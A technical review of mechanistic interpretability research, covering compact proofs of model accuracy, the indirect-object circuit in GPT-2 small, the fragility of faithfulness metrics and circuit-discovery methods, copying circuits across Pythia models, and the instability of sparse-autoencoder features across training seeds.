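Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by what each could be used to prove about a network's accuracy. This method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A small network's accuracy can be established by running it on every input. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee nearly the same accuracy with much less computation.

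Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation was that attention favours larger numbers and the network copies whatever it attends to. To turn this into a proof, they split the network into parts and assumed that anything they hadn't explained would push the output as far as possible from the right answer. They then counted the inputs for which the network would still answer correctly.

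| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check the parts on sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less compute than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

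Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks that combined rearrangements of five objects:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |
| Five-point structure | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average of 50.4 per cent combines guarantees near 100 per cent for about half the networks with guarantees of zero for most of the others. Many of the networks that failed lacked part of the proposed structure. The average was 91.7 per cent for the 55 networks that did not visibly depart from that structure.

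The zero for cosets doesn't refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal explanation into a proof, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. But the interventions that Stander and colleagues cited in its support were also weak evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network where the account could not hold, the effects were in the same direction.

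A tight guarantee is much stronger evidence that an explanation captures what produces the right answers. But a different explanation might support an equally good proof, so the guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is unique.

### Addition in a language model

For these small networks, researchers can list every input and know the correct answer to each. They have no such list for a language model, and for much of what it writes there is no single correct answer to prove anything about. Researchers have so far written compact proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as another obstacle.

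Worst-case assumptions also weaken guarantees more as a network grows. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The resulting guarantee was useless, even for a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

The algorithm itself may also differ. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, handles months, weekdays and hours. Finding the month six months after August requires addition modulo 12. Llama does this with its mechanism for ordinary base-10 addition, in which 8 + 6 = 14, instead of a separate 12-position clock. The 28 neurons identified in the study respond in waves, as in the small networks, but the waves follow the full sum instead of the remainder. According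 to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), even this shared mechanism consists of several parallel computations that identify the answer only in combination.

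## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Researchers have no complete list of a language model's inputs, so they rely mostly on ablation and patching. They have used these methods most often on the name-completion task from the dispute over subspaces. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Researchers call the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object.

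In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed a circuit for this task, and it became the most studied circuit in any language model. They made test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

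### Seven kinds of attention head

A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the remaining one. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does much the same using 26 of its 144 attention heads.

| Kind of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal a repeat |
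| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copied information to detect the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Replace the name movers when a researcher ablates them |

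"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a head's activity only along chosen routes. The replacement activity came from a sentence with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. Patching the direct routes to the output identified the name movers. Patching the routes to the name movers' queries identified the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John). Patching the routes into those heads identified the heads that detect the repeated name.

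The S-inhibition heads transmit two signals: the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' activity with their activity on altered sentences. Swapping the first two names, for instance, reverses the position signal but leaves the name signal alone. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each signal is 1 if it is intact and −1 if it is reversed. The position has more than twice the effect, so the name movers mainly avoid a place in the sentence, whichever name is there.

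The circuit also suggests a way to make the model fail. If a repeat marks the name to avoid, repeating Mary's name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23 per cent, while adding another mention of John lowered it to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The circuit leaves out the MLPs, although ablating all but the first makes the model prefer the wrong name.

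### Backup heads

To the researchers' surprise, ablating all three name movers together lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent. Some heads in the later layers that had contributed little became the main contributors, and Wang and colleagues called eight of these heads "backup name movers". The two negative heads also did less to lower the right name's score, and one began to raise it.

According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), backup heads and negative heads compensate for the loss of the name movers in different ways. Negative heads suppress a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they suppress it less when the name movers are removed. The name movers' output normally makes backup heads attend less to the correct name, so they attend to it more when that output is removed.

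An ablation measures a head's own contribution minus any compensation from other heads. If a head contributes 2 units and removing it makes later heads contribute 1.8 more, the measured effect is 0.2.

In the XOR networks, both duplicate units worked all the time. Here the ablation activates the backup heads, which violates one of the assumptions behind patching, that it doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. A description of the intact model could omit most of the backup heads, but they are needed to predict the result of an ablation.

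Other models also compensate for ablated components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when a model recalls facts, ablating one attention layer increases the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how Pythia-1B compensates for the ablation of single heads, using a million tokens of its training text. The model compensated for many heads in later layers, but only partly, so ablating them still had a small effect.

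### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways, each time ablating heads by replacing their activity with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name repeats but keeps the information that a name should come next. Below, F is the average logit difference, M is the full model and C is the circuit.

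They measured faithfulness by comparing F(C), the circuit's score, with F(M), the full model's. The circuit scored 3.10 against the model's 3.56, or 87 per cent. A smaller version without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured that version even though it lacks known parts of the circuit.

A complete circuit should also respond to further damage in the same way as the model. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

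|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Suppose a model contained two identical circuits, either of which could do the task. One of them alone would be faithful. But removing it would leave C with nothing, while M would still have a working duplicate.

With 26 heads there are about 67 million sets of heads to check, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. The circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, and the cut-down version did much worse. But when they searched for the sets that cause the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them. The same search found similarly large gaps for the cut-down version.

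A head passes the minimality test if removing it changes the circuit's score, at least after some others have been removed. Every head passed, but for some the change was only about 1 per cent of the model's score. The evidence for the main classes of heads is good, but these tests don't establish that the circuit consists of exactly these 26 heads.

### The score depends on the ablation

The 87 per cent figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the procedure.

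| Change in procedure | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Replace activity with its value on one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position instead of particular ones | Lower |
| Calculate the average activity from more sentences | Higher |
| Use sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

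Some procedures gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. Wang and colleagues' circuit specifies connections and word positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it at that level of detail, the median score was well over 100 per cent, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent.

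Scores for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues took this as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that extreme scores are mostly harmless, because they tend to occur where the full model's logit difference is small. If it is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000 per cent. This explains the outliers better than it does the ordinary spread, since even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

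The type of ablation also partly determines what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew, because the program Tracr had compiled it from code. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. Setting that connection's activity to zero destroys the information, so the connection looks essential, but replacing the activity with its value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, and the connection then looks unnecessary.

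Earlier researchers had found that three discovery methods made mistakes on this network. Those methods replaced activity with values from other inputs, but the researchers had compared the results with the circuit for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit for the matching type of ablation, all three methods made no mistakes. Some circuits therefore differ because researchers asked different questions, just as the PC12 model needed 12 parameters for one set of predictions and 18 for another.

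### Circuit discovery as statistical estimation

Other disagreements arise even when the question stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. For a connection e, a prompt x and an altered prompt x′, the score is

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here Y is a measure of the output, such as the logit difference, and Mₑ is the activity that the connection carries. The model runs on x both times, but in the first term this connection carries the activity it has on x′. If the logit difference is 3.5 normally and 2.9 with the patch, the score is −0.6. Researchers want the average of S over all prompts in the task. They estimate it from a finite sample and keep the connections with the largest estimated effects.

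Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. Exact scores require rerunning the model for each of its 32,491 connections, so most researchers use a faster approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP multiplies the change in a connection's activity by Y's sensitivity to small changes in that activity. The standard deviation of the EAP scores often exceeded their mean.

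Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 per cent of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10 per cent if the two are equal. But when only the top connections are kept, even small errors change the circuit, because they move connections near the cutoff from one side to the other.

To measure the effect on circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, which builds new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with repeats allowed. For each combination of model and task, they ran the discovery procedure on 100 such datasets and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The mean Jaccard index across all combinations was 0.561. On the indirect-object task, it was 0.67 for GPT-2 small and 0.39 and 0.34 for two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

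GPT-2 small had a perfect index of 1 on a grammar task, but its circuit for that task had only one connection. Without that case, the overall mean falls to about 0.50. The Llama circuits for the indirect-object task gave a different answer from the full model on about two-thirds of the prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that do match the full model's answers.

The choice of scoring method mattered more than the choice of prompts. The table compares several circuits for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task with the most typical one, which has 20 connections. EAP-IG refines EAP by averaging the slope over several steps between two states.

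| Scoring method | Connections | Shared with the typical circuit | Jaccard index | Prompts with a different answer from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, steps between the two prompts | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 11% |
| Slope at the two prompts only | 19 | 16 | 0.70 | 11% |
| EAP | 12 | 9 | 0.39 | 10% |
| EAP-IG, steps between the two activities | 5 | 1 | 0.04 | 10% |

The first and last circuits share one connection and reproduce the model's answers about equally well, which is some evidence that the tests don't determine the circuit. The evidence isn't strong, because the error was between 10 and 14 per cent for every setting, and the error measure may be too lenient to distinguish good circuits from bad ones. Some overlaps in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct were also below 0.1. The lowest on the indirect-object task was 0.071, which for circuits this small means one shared connection out of 14.

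Méloux and colleagues did find overlap between circuits, however, when they varied many settings at once on another task, in which GPT-2 small has to name a later year than the one in the prompt. They obtained 330 circuits, but only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any of them, and seven appeared in more than 70 per cent of the circuits. The circuits may therefore have a stable core, even though their other connections vary.

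The Jaccard index can also understate agreement when one circuit contains another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way to train a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections. Pairs of its indirect-object circuits from different random seeds had a median Jaccard index of 0.53, 205 times the value expected by chance, but 93 per cent of the smaller circuit typically lay inside the larger one.

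Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. Instability means the result changes when the data or settings change, and some of it may be noise that more prompts or better methods would remove. High instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

A stable result doesn't prove identifiability. For example, if ACDC tested two interchangeable heads in the same order each time, it would always return the same one.

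Wu and colleagues show that better methods remove some of the noise. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in activity. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each step by the change during that step, then adds the results. Suppose a connection's activity rises by 0.9 in the first step, where the slope is 1, and by 0.1 in the second, where the slope is 5. The average slope is 3 and the total change is 1, so EAP-IG gives 3, whereas CEAP gives 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits from separate sets of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

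### Different sentences, different circuits

Averaging over prompts makes sense only if the model handles them all the same way. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The circuits for the indirect-object task also depended on the template.

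An average can hide such differences. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Faithfulness here is 1 for a circuit that matches the model perfectly and 0 for an empty circuit.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
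|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scored well on both tasks, and 98 per cent of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then wrote variants of the indirect-object task, for example with three people instead of two, and checked whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. They compared seven pairs of variants in GPT-2 small. Circuits transferred in only one direction for six pairs and in neither direction for the seventh. One-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other. More prompts would not resolve this kind of variation, so Rai and colleagues recommend sorting the prompts into groups with similar scores and finding a circuit for each group.

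### Running one analysis 15,840 ways

A pre-registered study in August 2026 combined many of these choices. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and the study tested whether two competent analysts would file the same statement about a circuit. It covered the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. Fixed code turned each circuit into a standard statement about properties such as its size and location in the model.

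Only 7,561 of the combinations produced a statement. Among these, 73.2 per cent of pairs gave different statements, and the most common statement made up 41.1 per cent of the total. The median overlap between circuits was 4 per cent.

Much of the disagreement was about circuit size. Requiring every analyst to use the same evaluation metric reduced the rate of differing statements to 59.4 per cent. Comparing only circuits of the same size, and leaving size out of the statement, reduced it to 27.1 per cent. The rate for random circuits under the same conditions was about 38 per cent, so the discovery methods' results were more consistent than chance.

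The 27.1 per cent figure averages two very different groups. About a third of the surviving circuits had only 10 connections, which is very few for a task that Wang and colleagues attributed to 26 heads. Another third had 5,000 or 10,000 connections and all led to the same statement. Without these large circuits, the rate rises to about 45 per cent.

The study also concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable in function, because they tended to be right on different prompts. It measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

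kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The resulting kappa was 0.015. But many of the circuits performed near chance, and two such circuits will have a kappa near zero whatever they contain. About half of the surviving circuits also came from one evaluation metric, so the pool was not a balanced sample of the settings.

Kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95 per cent, so poor circuits can't fully explain the low values. But a low kappa means less when accuracy is high. If two circuits are each right on 95 per cent of prompts and their errors are independent, they agree about 90 per cent of the time but have a kappa of zero. A fairer test would compare only circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour well, since circuits with different connections can do the same job, as some in Pythia do.

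The results come from one model and one task. The plan for a smaller replication on Pythia-160M was fixed in advance, but the study appeared before any part of the replication had been run.

The study proposes a test of whether a statement is reliable enough to file. The analyst lists all the defensible settings, publishes the code that turns circuits into statements, and calculates the share of settings that give the most common statement. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, that share would have to be at least 90 per cent. A regulator could apply this test without deciding which settings are correct. But the result depends on which settings the analyst lists, and a wrong statement would pass if the methods shared the same error.

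## Copying circuits in Pythia that differ in structure but not in function

Mahale's pre-registered study of the indirect-object task, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), found that the circuits shared few connections and tended to be right on different prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) also found that circuits for a single task differed in many of their connections, but concluded that they all performed the same function. They call this "phantom specialization" because the circuits only appear to be specialized for different inputs.

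### Copying rare and common words

In the main task, a model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to predict D. The letters stand for unrelated words, so the model can't predict D from their meaning and has to find the earlier A B C and copy the word that followed. In the actual prompts, five words precede the target, ten unrelated words follow it, and then the first five repeat.

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether the circuit depends on how common the words are. They sorted words into four bands, centred on about 2, 8, 29 and 100 occurrences per million in Pythia's training text. Each band had 703 words with the same mix of lengths. A control condition mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They generated three sets of prompts for each condition and used each set to extract a circuit from each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million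 to 1.4 billion weights. This gave 75 circuits.

The four larger models predict the right word at least 92.9 per cent of the time in every band. Pythia-70M is right only 30 to 67 per cent of the time, so its circuits are weaker evidence.

### How near-ties decide what is kept

The circuits came from ACDC, which here patched each connection with its activity on a prompt with no repetition to copy. The search is greedy, so it never reverses a deletion, and each deletion changes the effect of removing the remaining connections.

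Suppose two connections, P and Q, carry the same signal, and ACDC deletes any connection whose removal changes the output by less than 0.001. ACDC tests P first. On one set of prompts, removing P changes the output by 0.0009, so ACDC deletes it. Q then carries the signal alone, and ACDC keeps it because removing it would now have a large effect. On another set of prompts, removing P changes the output by 0.0011. This difference of 0.0002 is enough for ACDC to keep P, and it can then delete Q instead.

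Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for such marginal choices by ranking all the connections with a different method, EAP-IG. If ACDC kept 1,000 connections, for example, they checked which of them were in EAP-IG's top 1,000. Of the connections that ACDC selected in only one of the five conditions, 59 to 84 per cent fell outside this top group, compared with 20 to 32 per cent of those it selected in all five.

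### Overlap and accuracy

The table compares how much the circuits overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, with how well they work on inputs from other conditions.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
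| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Two circuits from the same word-frequency band overlap only slightly more than two from different bands. The difference is statistically reliable, but most of the variation between circuits also appears within a single band. Someone who extracted only one circuit per band could easily mistake this variation for an effect of word frequency.

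Accuracy falls by only a few points on average when a circuit is applied to another band, but some circuits in Pythia-1.4B lose more. Circuits from the two bands of more common words scored 71.7 per cent on the two bands of rarer words, whose own circuits scored 80 and 86 per cent. Circuits from the rarer words lost no accuracy on the more common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the others.

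The test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. This estimate treats the 15 comparisons per model as independent, although they share circuits and data. The test found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in every model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect the advantage comes from the type of ablation, since it vanished when they replaced activity with zeros. But using zeros also reduced the circuits' accuracy to almost nothing in the three largest models, which left little to compare. When they used average activity instead, the advantage rose to about 7 points in two of the models, though it was no longer statistically significant. The evidence is therefore stronger against strong specialization than against slight specialization.

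### A shared core and a variable periphery

Bayat Makou and colleagues call the connections that appear in all five conditions the universal core. On its own, the core recovers less of the full circuit's accuracy as the models grow, from 71 per cent in Pythia-70M to 14 per cent in Pythia-1.4B.

A looser definition of the core works much better. Connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99 per cent of the full circuit's performance in every model above 70M, and slightly outperform the full circuit in the two largest models. This larger core still varies somewhat from band to band. In Pythia-1.4B, the bands' versions of it overlap by 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the full circuits.

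Connections that appear in only one condition recover nothing by themselves and add almost nothing to the larger core. They are also unstable, since 87 to 93 per cent of them were found in only one of the three extractions. By comparison, 57 to 82 per cent of the universal core's connections were found in all three.

Another of the paper's results is less informative than it looks, because the test apparently repeats the comparison of whole circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that adding each band's specific connections to the universal core raised accuracy on other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the band itself. But in all five models, the band's own gain equals the entire gap between the universal core and the full circuit. Connections unique to one band can't account for that gain if they add almost nothing. The test apparently added every connection outside the universal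 core, including many that other bands share.

The universal core contains the attention heads that earlier research had linked to copying, namely previous-token heads and induction heads. Both types also appear in the indirect-object circuit. In the copying task, an induction head at the second C uses information from the previous-token heads to find the word that followed the first C, and copies it. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the word to be copied have connections in the universal core.

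### Swapping internal states

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether the model's representations of rare and common words are interchangeable. In interchange interventions, they replaced the residual stream at the final position of one prompt with its value from a second prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output changed to the second prompt's word at least 94 per cent of the time. Using prompts from different bands instead of the same band changed the average by at most 0.4 percentage points.

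This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because the swap was made where it worked best, late in the model. In three of the five models, including Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, that was after the last layer. At that point the residual stream at the final position alone determines the output, so the model must give the second prompt's answer, however it was computed. In the other two models, only two layers remained after the swap.

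The model's prediction does settle later for rare words than for common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues read off the provisional prediction after each layer, and in Pythia-1.4B they found a delay of about seven of the 24 layers. They could not identify the cause.

### Judging by component or by connection

A circuit's score depends heavily on what the researcher leaves intact. In evaluation by connection, only the selected connections keep their normal activity. In evaluation by component, an attention head or MLP with at least one selected connection keeps all its outgoing connections. If a head sends its output to 50 later components and the circuit includes only one of these connections, evaluation by component also keeps the 49 that the discovery method rejected.

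The table shows the effect on the universal core.

| Model | Full circuit, by connection | Universal core, by connection | Universal core, by component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 41.7% | 29.5% | 51.3% |
| 160M | 92.2% | 61.8% | 95.4% |
| 410M | 96.4% | 51.4% | 98.9% |
| 1B | 93.1% | 41.7% | 99.1% |
| 1.4B | 87.9% | 12.4% | 97.4% |

In Pythia-1.4B, evaluation by component raises the core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. In every model, this evaluation makes the core look better than the full circuit it came from. A high score on this test supports a claim about which components matter, but not about how they are connected.

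The analysis of connections has a similar limitation, because ACDC decides whether to keep each connection only once for the whole prompt. If two bands used the same connection at different words, their circuits would look the same. A separate check found slight differences of this kind, but Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test whether they affect accuracy.

### Networks with two rules

A test that finds no specialization is informative only if it could have detected it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicated which rule applied. Under one rule, the network had to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the last token. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorized during training.

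Seven networks learned both rules. In six, ablating the attention heads after the first layer destroyed copying but spared the memorized answers, while ablating the MLPs there did the reverse. Bayat Makou and colleagues applied their usual procedure to these six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on one another's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an average overlap of 0.21, and their accuracy fell from 99.9 to 57.7 per cent on the other rule's prompts. The procedure distinguished the two rules in all six networks.

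The rules in these networks are easy to separate because they used different kinds of components. Bayat Makou and colleagues excluded the seventh network because its memorized rule also relied on attention. Two mechanisms in a language model might also share components, and the control doesn't show whether the procedure would detect them in that case.

### Subject–verb agreement

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on a grammar task. After "The curtains near the scaffold", the model has to rank "are" above "is", even though the nearer noun is singular. They extracted another 75 circuits and based the main comparison on three frequency bands with matching word lengths.

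The circuits again differed between bands, with average overlaps of 0.54 to 0.84, but circuits within a band differed by a similar amount. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band, of 1.9 percentage points. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99.6 to 103.8 per cent of the circuits' accuracy.

Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and in four of the five models they no longer transferred better than the others. This fits the explanation that their advantage in copying came from their size.

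### Comparison with the indirect-object task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits non-unique if two different circuits reproduce the model's performance within a chosen tolerance, and strongly non-unique if the two also overlap little. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that discovery methods sample from an equivalence class, a set of circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function. Which circuits belong to the class depends on the test, because two circuits can have the same average accuracy and still fail on different prompts.

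Mahale used this difference to argue against the equivalence-class explanation, because the indirect-object circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts but had a kappa near zero.

The copying circuits look much the same by this measure. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues took this as a sign that the averages weren't hiding differences, but circuits this accurate would agree about as often if their errors were independent. Two such circuits of accuracy p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is about 79 to 93 per cent for these circuits' average accuracies of 0.879 to 0.964. Kappa was between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands but, oddly, near zero for circuits from the same band. Each extraction had its own test prompts, and if the same-band comparison paired results from different prompts, its kappa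 would be near zero however similarly the circuits behaved.

Two circuits could have a low kappa even if they share the copying mechanism, because they may lack different supporting connections and so fail on different prompts. Pythia-1.4B is right on 97.9 per cent of the copying prompts and its circuits on 87.9 per cent, so most of the circuits' errors come from deleting connections.

The measure of agreement therefore explains part of the conflict, but the studies also differ in other ways:

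- **Circuit quality.** Above 70M, every copying circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy, whereas many of the indirect-object circuits performed near chance.
- **Extraction method.** Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the prompts and kept ACDC's settings fixed for each model. Mahale used faster gradient-based methods and varied the settings, including the type of ablation. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG at the same circuit sizes, its circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the larger models' accuracy.
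- **Task.** The models seem to have only one way to copy. When the target came before the five words instead of after them, Pythia-160M never predicted it, and 94 per cent of the time it gave the word that had followed them. The indirect-object task combines several signals and has backup heads, so there are more ways for circuits to differ.

The two studies don't show how much each difference matters. A direct comparison would apply both kinds of method to both tasks, keep only circuits that reach the same accuracy, and test them all on the same prompts.

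### The parallel with stiff and sloppy directions

The copying circuits resemble a sloppy model in that the evidence determines some features much better than others. The shared core is like a stiff combination of parameters because it recurs across extractions, while the remaining connections are like sloppy combinations because many different selections of them give almost the same accuracy.

The comparison is limited because the core consists of the connections that a particular algorithm keeps selecting. Bayat Makou and colleagues also didn't measure whether the circuits have the spread of sensitivities that would make them sloppy in the biologists' sense.

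In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core needs many additional connections to work well, but the exact set can vary.

When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed a circuit and left everything else intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44 per cent for the other six. This suggests that, despite the variation, the model has no complete spare copying circuit, only substitutes for many individual connections.

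## Circuits built from learned features

The attention heads and MLPs that make up the copying circuits are too coarse for many purposes because one head or MLP does unrelated jobs on different inputs. Neurons are smaller, but many respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) attribute this to superposition, where a model spreads each concept across many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

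Circuit accounts of large language models therefore often use learned features instead of neurons or heads. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activity, and researchers find features by training a second network on the model's activity. Features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but using them means that the units of the explanation are fitted too. Resampling the prompts changed which connections belonged to the GPT-2 small circuits, but every analyst started from the same 144 heads. Analysts who train their own features may start from different sets of units.

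### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a layer's activity x as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, gives each feature a strength, and the function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. The result, f, is the sparse code. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds them up to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimizes

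loss = |x − x̂|² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, often the sum of their strengths, and λ sets its weight. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

Leask and colleagues illustrate the penalty's effect on features with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents a blue square as (1, 1), where the first number stands for blue and the second for square. A dictionary with separate "blue" and "square" directions needs two features of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a single "blue square" direction of length one needs one feature of strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activity exactly, so training favours the combined feature even if the network handles colour and shape separately. Three colours and three shapes require six separate features or nine combined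 ones, so a larger dictionary has more room for combinations.

### Different seeds, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired features across the two SAEs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

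By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. SAEs for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

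*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each feature recurs across many training runs on GPT-2. It called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The table compares dictionaries of 16,384 features. The JumpReLU variant learns a separate threshold for each feature.

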